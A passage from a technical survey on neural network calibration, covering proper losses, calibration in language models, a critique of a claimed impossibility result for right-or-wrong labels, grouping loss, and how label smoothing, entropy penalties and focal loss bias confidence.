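Logistic regression shows that minimizing a proper loss does not by itself guarantee calibration. In a counterexample from Błasiok and colleagues, the two classes are equally common, with class 0 inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1 and class 1 inputs between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps, and the curve with the lowest cross-entropy is $1/(1+e^{-wx})$ with $w\approx1.45$.

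Near $x=1$, this model gives class 1 a probability of 0.81, although the true probability is 0.5 just below that point and 1 just above it. The model is overconfident in the middle and underconfident outside, with an ECE of about 0.12. A constant prediction of 0.5, which logistic regression could also have produced, is perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss. The miscalibration occurs even with unlimited data, so overfitting is not the cause. A suitable adjustment of the logits would lower the loss, but the model cannot make it because its logit is linear in $x$.

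A deep network can learn simple adjustments to its own output, because a few extra layers are enough to compute them. Błasiok and colleagues formalize this for training that minimizes squared error plus $\lambda$ times a measure of the network's complexity. If any simple adjustment adds at most 1 to the complexity, the network that minimizes this objective has a post-processing gap of at most $\lambda$, and therefore a smooth calibration error (smCE) of at most $\sqrt\lambda$. That ordinary gradient descent behaves this way is a conjecture, but they consider it plausible that a well-trained network would not leave such an easy improvement unused.

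The theorem concerns the expected loss on new data, whereas training lowers the loss on the training set. The older image classifiers fitted small training sets completely, so their training and test losses diverged. A network trained on far more data than it can memorize must make mistakes on its training items too. If it is wrong on 10% of them, the training loss in the worked example becomes $\ln(1+e^{-s})+0.1\,s$, identical to the test loss, and training stops increasing the margin at 2.2. When a model trains on each example only once, every batch is effectively test data until the model has trained on it, so raising confidence on answers that are often wrong raises the training loss immediately.

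### Language models

Language-model pretraining comes close to this ideal. It minimizes cross-entropy on the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large amount of text, often in a single pass. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that this minimizes KL divergence, as it does in a classifier, and so promotes calibration when the training data represent the task. For a multiple-choice question, the next token can be the whole answer, and earlier studies have often found pretrained models calibrated on such questions.

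Open questions are harder because many sentences can express the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses per question and grouped them by meaning. They took the most common answer as the model's answer and its share of the samples as the confidence. They extended the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues to this case, showing that a model is perfectly calibrated on its grouped answers exactly when raising or lowering the leading answer's probability, according to the model's current confidence, cannot reduce cross-entropy.

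To make such a change, a model that writes one token at a time must be able to estimate, before it starts, how likely it is to reach each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that pretrained models would be calibrated when they answer directly, but might not be when they first reason at length. They ran more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and factual questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest, and their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy.

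The same pretrained models became underconfident when they reasoned before answering mathematics questions. On grade-school problems, the models' most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-on modules to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were better calibrated, which supports the proposed mechanism more directly than the overall pattern does.

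Later training can worsen the calibration a model gains in pretraining. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that calibration deteriorated significantly in open models after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model and found that the version fine-tuned only with cross-entropy was better calibrated than one that also underwent preference optimization, which is not based on a proper loss.

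Cross-entropy fine-tuning can still make a model's confidence less reliable. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than the pretraining text and training often repeats them, so the model can again fit its examples too closely. The number of passes over the data matters. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned models for ten epochs and measured how well their confidence separated good outputs from bad ones, which is closer to AUROC than to calibration. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, this score fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next.

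Long texts are another exception, even for pretrained models. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's uncertainty over the text it generates with its loss on human text. The two should be equal on average, but there is a gap between them that shrinks only very slowly as models grow.

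## What right-or-wrong labels can and cannot teach about confidence

If minimizing a proper loss can produce calibrated confidence, then networks can learn it from labels that show only whether an answer is right. Such labels do have limits, but not the one Nair and Sinaga claimed to have proved in September 2025. Both of their main arguments fail, and simple examples contradict their theorem. It states that if the true probabilities of being right take more than two values, no network can learn from such labels a confidence that is both calibrated (ECE below 0.1) and spread out (standard deviation above 0.15). They present this as the root cause of language models' confident falsehoods.

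### Two arguments for impossibility

Nair and Sinaga note that a label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, whereas picking out one of $k$ equally likely levels of confidence takes $\log_2 k$ bits, or 3 bits for eight levels. They conclude that at least $\log_2 k-1$ bits are missing and that no algorithm can recover them. A right answer gets the same label whether it had a 60% or a 90% chance of being right.

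Their gradient argument concerns a confidence head that minimizes squared error. For every right answer, the gradient is proportional to $c-1$, where $c$ is the confidence, whatever the true probability. Each training step therefore shrinks the difference in confidence between any two right answers by the same fraction, which depends only on the learning rate and the weight of the confidence loss. They conclude that all right answers end up with the same confidence.

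### Why the arguments fail

The one-bit limit applies to each label, but training uses many labels. One toss of a bent coin also carries at most one bit, yet 1,000 tosses are usually enough to estimate the chance of heads to within about 0.03. Because similar inputs pass through the same weights, a network can pool their labels to work out its confidence on each input, rather than relying on that input's label alone.

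In practice a label carries much less than one bit. If half of the inputs have a 60% chance of a right answer and half have a 90% chance, one label gives only about 0.09 bits of information about which half an input belongs to. A few hundred labels are still plenty to tell the two levels apart, although the information argument implies that a network could not learn even these.

Nair and Sinaga's own formulas allow for this. Their bound on the trade-off between calibration and spread is of order $(\log k)/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so it vanishes as the data grow. The main term of their lower bound on ECE is

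$$\frac{1}{2k}\left(1-\frac{n}{e^{H}}\right),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the true confidence levels. For $k$ equally common levels $e^H=k$, so this term is zero or negative once there are as many examples as levels. Their toy problem has 1,050 training examples.

The gradient argument leaves out the wrong answers. Under squared error, a right answer contributes a gradient of $2(c-1)$, which raises the confidence, and a wrong answer contributes $2c$, which lowers it. For inputs on which the network is right with probability $p$, the average is

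$$2p(c-1)+2(1-p)c=2(c-p),$$

which is zero only at $c=p$. Nair and Sinaga prove the same thing in a lemma of their own, which states that the true probability minimizes the Brier score. They then argue that training on right-or-wrong labels misses this optimum, and that confidence converges to the average accuracy on right answers and to one minus that on wrong answers. A network could do this only if it knew which of its answers were wrong, and in that case confidences of 1 and 0 would have a lower Brier score still.

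Suppose a network answers correctly 60% of the time on one group of inputs and 90% of the time on another, equally common group. Its confidence head can distinguish the groups and starts at 0.5 for both. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent on the average squared error changes a group's confidence from $c$ to $c-0.2(c-p)$, where $p$ is the network's accuracy on that group.

| Step | Confidence, 60% group | Confidence, 90% group | Difference |
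|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.580 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 0.567 | 0.769 | 0.202 |
| 10 | 0.589 | 0.857 | 0.268 |
| 30 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.300 |

The difference grows, although it should stay at zero according to the gradient argument. At the end, the ECE is zero and the standard deviation is 0.15, which is Nair and Sinaga's threshold. Adding a third group of equal size with 30% accuracy gives confidences of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The ECE is still zero, but there are now three confidence levels and the standard deviation is 0.245, so this is a counterexample to the theorem.

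The table uses exact averages, but a finite number of labels is also enough. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove a guarantee for any fixed division of the inputs into $B$ groups. Let $\pi_b$ be the true accuracy in group $b$, and let $\hat\pi_b$ and $\hat V_b$ be the mean and variance of its $N_b$ labels. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every group satisfies

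$$|\hat\pi_b-\pi_b|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_b\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}}+\frac{3\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}.$$

The guarantee holds for any data distribution, provided the labels are independent draws from it. With 1,000 labels in each of the two groups and observed accuracies of 0.6 and 0.9, the errors are at most about 0.057 and 0.039 with 90% probability, which is small enough to separate the groups.

### The experiments

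Nair and Sinaga also tested their claim on three sets of small images: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They tried four training methods and two post-training corrections on each set. Within a table row, the lowest ECE and the widest spread may come from different methods.

| Dataset | Training methods that met both criteria | Lowest ECE in training | Widest spread in training | Corrections that met both criteria |
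|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 of 4 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0 of 2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0 of 4 | 0.026 | 0.195 | 1 of 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 of 4 | 0.017 | 0.144 | 1 of 2 |

As noted earlier, no exactly calibrated model as accurate as the MNIST networks could reach a standard deviation of 0.15, whatever labels it learned from. The permitted ECE of 0.1 makes that spread possible. A model with mean confidence $m$ can have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, which reaches 0.15 once $m$ falls to 0.977. At 99% accuracy, a mean confidence that low implies an ECE of at least 0.013. But a model can also meet both criteria with confidence scores that are useless. If it gives zero confidence to a random 2.5% of its answers and full confidence to the rest, its standard deviation is 0.156 and its ECE is about 0.035. On a dataset this easy, a model can meet the spread criterion only by being underconfident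 on average, so the MNIST failures are not evidence against the labels.

The results on the other two datasets are closer. On CIFAR-10, the widest spread missed the threshold by only 0.006. Temperature scaling met both criteria on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Nair and Sinaga do not count this as learning, because the correction uses held-out labels. But those labels are the same kind as the training labels, and the single temperature fitted to them cannot create differences between inputs that the network has not already learned.

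A result on Nair and Sinaga's last dataset refutes the theorem that no training method can meet both criteria. On synthetic medical data, a network trained with only right-or-wrong supervision and no later correction had an accuracy of 0.880, an ECE of 0.019 and a standard deviation of 0.202. They list it in their table as meeting both criteria. A version with extra penalties for confident errors did not meet both, because its ECE was 0.113.

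### When no wrong answers remain

The gradient argument does apply in one case, when a network has memorized its training set. All its training answers are then right, so every label the confidence head receives is 1. In the two-group example, the head would learn a confidence of 1 for both groups, even if the network's accuracy on new inputs were still 60% and 90%.

Separate confidence outputs are hard to train when the classifier makes few mistakes. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) describes large networks that learned to classify every example in a small training set. Without mistakes to learn from, their confidence outputs deteriorated and began to give low confidence to examples that should have been easy. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, noted that overfitting leaves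 few errors to train on and that a held-out set does not easily solve the problem. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes only about 50 mistakes on 5,000 held-out examples, and holding out more examples leaves fewer to train the classifier.

Corbière and colleagues instead trained the confidence output to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. This target varies even among right answers and requires no extra labels. In their image experiments, the resulting confidence identified errors better than the top softmax probability did. However, it is not a calibrated probability of being right. If a two-class model correctly assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the average target is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$, although the model is right 80% of the time.

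Memorization also makes softmax confidence too high, as described earlier. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar et al., 2022) measured training and test ECE separately for a small vision transformer trained to distinguish cars from trucks. The network trained on 10,000 synthetic images for 100 epochs. Early on, both ECEs were below 0.05, even though the test error was above 20%. As the network memorized its training images, the training ECE went to zero and the test ECE rose until it was close to the test error. When every epoch used fresh images, the test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors.

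The labels were equally simple in both cases, so the difference came from memorization. Across several architectures, Carrell and colleagues found that the gap between training and test ECE was never larger than the gap between training and test error, which they present as an empirical regularity, not a law. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) found the same divergence with a newer optimizer, Muon, which brought training ECE close to zero while test ECE remained high.

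### Probabilities for single inputs

Even when a network avoids memorization, there is a limit to what anyone can guarantee about a single input. Every answer might have a 50% chance of being right, or the network might be always right on half of the inputs and always wrong on the rest, with the two kinds mixed too finely to show a pattern. If no input appears twice, no number of labels can distinguish these two situations.

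Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a version of this for confidence intervals. The theorem covers methods that give an interval for each input's true probability and are valid for every possible distribution of the data. If no input ever repeats, a 90% interval of this kind must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. When the true probability is 0.5 everywhere, the intervals must therefore have an average length of at least 0.9, however much data is available. When the true probability is 0.9 everywhere, the minimum average length is 0.5.

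The theorem limits what a method can certify without assumptions, but an estimate may still be accurate. If similar inputs have similar probabilities, a method can pool their labels, though this can take a lot of data. Barber cites classical results for smooth functions. They imply that if the probability changes at a limited rate across $d$ features, the best error a method can guarantee with $n$ examples shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/(2+d)}$. With ten features, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data. Neural networks do well only to the extent that real data have more structure than this smoothness assumption.

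Calibration is easier because it concerns groups of inputs. Gupta and colleagues show that any perfectly calibrated classifier divides the inputs into groups and assigns each group its correct frequency. There may be a single group containing every input, or groups so fine that every input gets its true probability. For a fixed, finite number of groups, enough labels can make the guarantee above as tight as desired.

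They also prove that temperature scaling cannot have such a guarantee for all distributions. Inputs with different confidences before scaling still have different confidences afterwards, so the method never pools them into groups. Temperature scaling can still work well in practice, but that depends on accuracy changing with confidence in a regular way.

### Easy and hard cases at the same confidence

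Calibration is a property of groups, so a calibrated confidence can be far from the true probability for every member of a group. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a set of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. If everyone in one half of the set has cancer and only 20% of the other half do, the classifier is perfectly calibrated, but the risk it assigns each patient is off by 0.4 from the cancer rate in that patient's half.

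The resulting error is the grouping loss. Let $Q$ be the true probability that the answer to a particular input is right, and let $q(c)$ again be the accuracy among answers with confidence $c$. The Brier score then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(c-o)^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-q(c))^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(Q-q(c))^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

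In the earlier example, a confidence of 0.75 for both groups is perfectly calibrated and has a grouping loss of 0.0225. Its Brier score is 0.1875, compared with 0.165 for confidences of 0.6 and 0.9. Training on squared error therefore favors separating the groups, if the network has features that distinguish them.

The grouping loss is hard to measure because $Q$ is unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take answers with similar confidence, use a decision tree to split them by the network's internal features, and compare accuracy between the parts on separate data. This method misses variation within each part, so it gives a lower bound on the grouping loss.

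They applied the method to 15 image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects. Correcting the overall calibration did not remove it. After the correction, ConvNeXt was still strongly overconfident on one group of images and underconfident on another. A language model that classified questions by topic showed grouping loss on topics absent from its training data, but the method detected none on familiar topics.

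*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found a similar problem in a language model that answers open questions. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and used the agreement between repeated answers as its confidence. Confidence was close to accuracy overall, but while calibration was satisfactory for questions about American and French people, it was very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. This confidence did not come from a head trained on right-or-wrong labels, so that kind of training cannot be the only cause of the problem. Calibrating each subgroup separately improved both the Brier score and the grouping loss.

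Grouping loss matters most when the confidence is close to the threshold for a decision. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) calculate how much worse it makes decisions than if they were based on the true probabilities. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted cancer risk is at least 0.5, they would treat everyone in the cancer example, including the half whose true risk is 0.2. If the harms of one unnecessary treatment and one missed cancer add up to 1, the average extra harm per patient is $0.5\times(0.5-0.2)=0.15$. No correction that depends only on the confidence can separate the low-risk patients from the rest.

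In tests on six pretrained language models and 14 hate-speech datasets, retraining only a model's last layer on yes-or-no labels led to better decisions than recalibrating its confidence. An estimate of how much grouping loss worsens decisions explained about half of the variation in the extra gain from this and similar methods over recalibration. ECE, the Brier score and the area under the ROC curve each explained at most a tenth. Recalibrating separately within regions of the model's internal features took less computation but gave smaller gains.

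Dividing inputs into smaller groups leaves fewer labels in each group, which makes the label frequencies less reliable. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with decision trees. A tree that puts all the data in one group has no calibration loss and a grouping loss of 0.15. Dividing the data further reduces the grouping loss to 0.12 but raises the calibration loss to 0.29. Finer groups can therefore worsen calibration when labels are scarce, but more labels make the frequencies more reliable and allow finer groups.

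## Label smoothing, entropy penalties and focal loss

Training with cross-entropy keeps raising a network's confidence after the network has memorized its training set. Label smoothing counters this by using labels that give the correct class slightly less than full probability. An entropy penalty raises the loss when the network concentrates its probability on one class, and focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already predicts well. None of these losses is strictly proper, so even with unlimited data, a network that minimizes one of them assigns the wrong confidence to most ambiguous inputs. Still, these networks are often better calibrated on test data than networks trained with cross-entropy.

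### Label smoothing

Label smoothing keeps cross-entropy but changes the labels. With $K$ classes and a smoothing rate $\varepsilon$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{LS}}=-\sum_k\Bigl[(1-\varepsilon)\,y_k+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\Bigr]\log p_k.$$

The gradient on each logit is still the network's probability minus the target. Training therefore raises the true class's logit while its probability is below the target and lowers it when the probability is above. With ten classes and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each other class. A network meets these targets when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln 91\approx4.5$. With the one-hot targets of ordinary cross-entropy, no finite gap is large enough.

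For inputs that belong to class $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, the optimal output $p_k$ is the average target, $(1-\varepsilon)\pi_k+\varepsilon/K$. In the ten-class example, true probabilities of 1 and 0.5 become outputs of 0.91 and 0.46. Smoothing multiplies all differences between inputs by $1-\varepsilon$, so the standard deviation of confidence falls by a tenth in this example. The order of the inputs stays the same, and anyone who knows $\varepsilon$ can recover the true probability as $(p_k-\varepsilon/K)/(1-\varepsilon)$.

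A variant called label relaxation removes the penalty for confidence above the target. *probly* (2026) describes its loss as zero whenever the labeled class has a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. The paper's benchmark sets $\alpha$ to 0.1, so any confidence between 0.9 and 1 in the labeled class gives zero loss.

### The entropy penalty

The entropy of the output, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. The penalized loss is $-\log p_y-\beta H(p)$, where $y$ is the true class and $\beta$ sets the strength. Its gradient on logit $k$ is

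$$p_k-y_k+\beta\,p_k\bigl(\log p_k+H(p)\bigr).$$

The extra term lowers the logits of probable classes and raises those of improbable ones. To find the optimum, replace the label $y_k$ by its average $\pi_k$ and set the gradient to zero:

$$\pi_k=p_k\bigl[1+\beta(\log p_k+H(p))\bigr].$$

This equation gives the true probability directly from the output. With two classes it becomes $\pi=p+\beta\,p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Finding the output for a given true probability requires solving the equation numerically. At $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, a true probability of 0.9 gives an output of 0.879, and the two never differ by more than about 0.022.

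The penalty compresses the spread of confidence most among ambiguous inputs. Near 0.5, it divides differences in confidence by $1+\beta$. When the label is certain, the optimal gap between the logits is about $1/\beta$. For $\beta = 0.1$ this gap is 10, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.99995. A penalty of this strength stops the logits from growing, but much later than label smoothing does.

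### Focal loss

Focal loss comes from object detection, where easy background examples vastly outnumber the objects. It multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the true class becomes more probable:

$$L_{\text{focal}}=-(1-p_y)^\gamma\log p_y.$$

Differentiating shows that each logit's gradient is the cross-entropy gradient times

$$\varphi(p_y)=(1-p_y)^\gamma-\gamma\,p_y(1-p_y)^{\gamma-1}\ln p_y.$$

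With an exponent $\gamma$ of 2, this factor is 1.22 when the predicted probability of the true class is 0.1, 0.60 when it is 0.5 and 0.03 when it is 0.9. Examples that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence therefore have little effect on training.

Suppose that one of two classes has a true probability $\pi$ and the network gives it probability $q$. The expected gradient is zero when $\pi(1-q)\varphi(q)=(1-\pi)\,q\,\varphi(1-q)$. For $\gamma=2$ this becomes

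$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\Bigl(\frac{q}{1-q}\Bigr)^2\,\frac{q-2(1-q)\ln(1-q)}{(1-q)-2q\ln q}.$$

At $q=0.694$ the right side is about 9, so $\pi$ is 0.90. The optimal output for a true probability of 0.90 is therefore about 0.69. With any number of classes, dividing each class's $p_k/\varphi(p_k)$ by the sum over all classes recovers the true probabilities from an optimal output. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* proves this formula and shows that the optimal output still ranks the classes of each input correctly.

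The same work proves that, with two classes, the optimum is underconfident unless the true probability is 0.5 or 1. With many classes, it can also be overconfident on very uncertain inputs. For $\gamma=2$, it is overconfident when the highest output is below about 0.10 and underconfident when the highest output is above about 0.30. There is no bias if all the classes with nonzero probability are equally probable.

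The table gives the optimal confidence for two classes under each loss.

| True probability | Label smoothing, rate 0.1 | Entropy penalty, strength 0.1 | Focal loss, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.590 | 0.591 | 0.538 |
| 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.627 |
| 0.90 | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.694 |
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.983 | 0.846 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.99995 | 1 |

If half of the inputs have a true probability of 0.6 and half have 0.9, the correct standard deviation of confidence is 0.15. Label smoothing reduces it to 0.135, the entropy penalty to 0.144 and focal loss to 0.078. Near certainty, however, focal loss increases spread. It widens the difference in confidence between inputs with true probabilities of 0.99 and 1 from 0.01 to 0.154.

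### Why a biased optimum can improve calibration

The two-class model from earlier is right on all its training items and 90% of its test items, with the same logit margin on every item. Cross-entropy drives its confidence toward 1, which is 0.10 too high for the test items. With a smoothing rate of 0.2, the training loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.90, so the model is perfectly calibrated on the test items. The same rate would make a model with 99% test accuracy underconfident by 0.09. Smoothing improves calibration only to the extent that its bias matches the overconfidence that overfitting would have caused.

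Focal loss works by slowing the growth of confidence, since its optimum is still full confidence when the label is certain. In the earlier single-margin approximation, the margin eventually grows with training time $t$ like $\tfrac13\ln t$ for $\gamma=2$, compared with $\ln t$ under cross-entropy. By the time cross-entropy reached a confidence of 0.9999, focal loss would have reached only 0.978.

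Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, explain the benefit by proving that focal loss is equivalent to applying a fixed function that raises confidence and then a proper loss. Training fits the raised confidence to the training labels, so the network's output, which is taken before the function is applied, is underconfident on the training data. On test data, where accuracy is lower, the output's confidence can be about right.

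With two classes, the confidence-raising function is nearly the same as multiplying the logits by $0.95\gamma+0.85$. At $\gamma=2$ the multiplier is 2.75, which turns a confidence of 0.694 into 0.905, close to the exact value of 0.90. Temperature scaling also multiplies the logits by a constant, so it can correct almost all of the bias of an optimally trained network.

This account implies that networks that generalize better need less regularization. Wang and colleagues found this when they looked for the settings with the lowest ECE. The best smoothing rate was 0.01 on SVHN (photographed house numbers), where their network was 95% accurate, and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, where it was 90% accurate. The best rate was 0.09, the highest they tried, on CIFAR-100 and 20 Newsgroups, where accuracy was 65% and 73%. When they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with 3,000 to 40,000 images, the best strengths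 of label smoothing and focal loss kept falling as the training set grew and accuracy rose.

Label smoothing can also overcorrect overconfidence and make calibration worse. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026), it raised ECE on CIFAR-100 from only 5.95% with cross-entropy to 11.02%. On an imbalanced version, where some classes had far fewer images, it lowered ECE from 21.70% to 9.21%. These figures deserve some caution because temperature scaling increased ECE on both datasets, which a correction fitted on similar held-out data should not normally do.

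### Comparisons with cross-entropy

Label smoothing and focal loss were already used to improve accuracy when researchers noticed their effect on confidence. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton showed in 2019 that label smoothing keeps networks from becoming overconfident. Mukhoti and colleagues reported a similar effect for focal loss in 2020 and recommended an exponent of 3. Komisarenko and Kull point out that these focal-loss networks needed little correction after training. The best temperature was often close to 1, whereas networks trained with cross-entropy typically need a temperature between 1.5 and 3.

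Mukhoti and colleagues also connected focal loss with the entropy penalty. For $\gamma\ge1$, $(1-p)^\gamma$ is at least $1-\gamma p$, so

$$-(1-p_y)^\gamma\log p_y\;\ge\;-\log p_y+\gamma\,p_y\log p_y\;\ge\;-\log p_y-\gamma H(p).$$

Focal loss is thus an upper bound on cross-entropy with an entropy penalty of strength $\gamma$. The two losses still have very different optima for near-certain inputs, as the table shows.

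Roschewitz and colleagues compared five training losses in their eight-task study of image classifiers: cross-entropy alone, cross-entropy with added label smoothing at a rate of 0.05, an added entropy penalty of 0.1, or both, and focal loss. The focal loss exponent was 5 when the true-class probability was below 0.2 and 3 otherwise. They used the same smoothing rate and penalty strength for every task, and chose these values for the best average calibration on familiar data because in practice nobody can tune a loss on data from a future shift.

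For networks trained from random weights, combining label smoothing with the entropy penalty gave the best calibration on shifted data, with the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On two sets of everyday photographs, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither smoothing nor the penalty was as consistent alone, and accuracy was similar under all the losses. For fine-tuned pretrained models, the combination also had the lowest error on shifted data in six of eight tasks, but its calibration on familiar data was often worse. That trade-off fits the explanation above. A shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so a bias toward low confidence is more useful on shifted data than on the data it was tuned for.

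The advantage disappeared after Roschewitz and colleagues recalibrated the models with a correction fitted after training, and no loss consistently beat cross-entropy. They concluded that anyone who plans to recalibrate does not need a special training loss.

In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, Horowitz and Gal (2026) extended the comparison to text and tabular data. They tuned each method by log loss on validation data, then measured test log loss before and after temperature scaling. The table shows six of their eleven settings. Jannis and Covertype are tabular datasets.

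| Setting | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Cross-entropy, rescaled | Label smoothing, rescaled | Focal loss, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207 | 0.229 | 0.182 | 0.186 | 0.219 | 0.181 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.768 | 0.807 | 0.837 | 0.768 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.470 | 1.482 | 1.496 | 1.442 | 1.456 | 1.495 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.813 | 0.641 | 0.785 | 0.731 | 0.636 | 0.707 |
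| Jannis | 0.713 | 0.717 | 0.796 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Covertype | 0.252 | 0.277 | 0.365 | 0.248 | 0.259 | 0.293 |

The improvement that temperature scaling brings to the cross-entropy network indicates how wrong the overall scale of its logits was. On CIFAR-100 the improvement was 0.072, and focal loss did very well there without any correction. On Covertype the improvement was only 0.004, so focal loss had little overconfidence to offset, and its log loss was 45% higher than that of cross-entropy. Temperature scaling removed much of this excess but not all of it, so a wrong scale was not the only problem with focal loss.

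Focal loss still had lower log loss than cross-entropy after rescaling in four of the five image settings. Label smoothing had higher log loss than cross-entropy in all five. Log loss depends on accuracy as well as calibration, but these results do not support treating focal loss and label smoothing as interchangeable.

### Adaptive smoothing and mixup

A single smoothing rate treats every example alike, although a network may be overconfident on some and underconfident on others. Margin-based label smoothing restricts the penalty to extreme outputs. It adds to cross-entropy

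$$\lambda\sum_k\max\bigl(0,\;\max_l z_l-z_k-m\bigr),$$

where the $z_k$ are the logits and $m$ is the largest gap that goes unpenalized. With $m=6$ and ten classes, a certain label leads to a confidence of about 0.978. If all the true class probabilities are within a factor of $e^6\approx403$ of each other, the optimum has no gap above the margin, so the penalty is zero and the output is unbiased. This avoids most of the distortion that ordinary smoothing causes for ambiguous inputs.

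*FedLAS* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2026) varies the smoothing rate by example. It sums the absolute values of the features in the network's last hidden layer, because strong activations tend to accompany easily recognized images, and compares the sum with a running average over recent training batches. A small additional network then determines whether strong activations raise the smoothing rate, to curb overconfidence, or lower it, to counter underconfidence. The rate stays between zero and twice its usual value.

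| Dataset and network | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, entropy penalty | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, margin-based | ECE, adaptive smoothing | ECE, adaptive margin-based | ECE, cross-entropy with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5.85% | 3.01% | 3.59% | 1.21% | 1.29% | 1.12% | 3.68% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 13.59% | 12.29% | 5.42% | 5.00% | 4.29% | 4.42% | 2.93% |
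| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 12.94% | 13.43% | 6.08% | 6.10% | 7.48% | 4.51% | 3.06% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.73% | 4.00% | 2.56% | 1.45% | 1.77% | 1.22% | 1.63% |

Bahavan and colleagues measured overconfidence and underconfidence separately and found that ordinary and margin-based smoothing reduced overconfidence mainly by increasing underconfidence. The adaptive versions had lower errors in both directions overall, with almost no change in accuracy, but adaptive smoothing did worse than ordinary smoothing with the larger network on CIFAR-100. Plain temperature scaling beat every training loss on that dataset.

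Calibration improved most in pretrained transformers fine-tuned to tell apart similar categories. On 200 species of birds, the ECE was 26.90% with cross-entropy, 5.36% with label smoothing and 2.85% with the adaptive version. On aircraft models, it fell less, from 25.62% with cross-entropy to 20.53% with label smoothing and 12.38% with the adaptive version. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

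Mixup softens labels by blending two randomly chosen examples and mixing their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a target of 0.7 for cat. The loss is still cross-entropy, and the optimal output for a blended input is its average mixed label. There is no equally simple formula for confidence on unblended inputs, because it depends on how the network generalizes from blended inputs to unblended ones. In the tests by Hebbalaguppe and colleagues, mixup lowered the ECE from 5.95% to 5.49% on CIFAR-100 and from 21.70% to 6.10% on the imbalanced version, and raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points on each.

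### Language models

Fine-tuning a language model on written answers is classification with one class for each token in the vocabulary, so $K$ is very large and $\varepsilon/K$ is negligible. Label smoothing therefore multiplies the probability of every likely token by about $1-\varepsilon$. This reduction compounds in longer answers. At a smoothing rate of 0.1, five tokens that would otherwise each have probability 1 would have a joint probability of only $0.9^5\approx0.59$. Measuring confidence on a one-token answer avoids the compounding.

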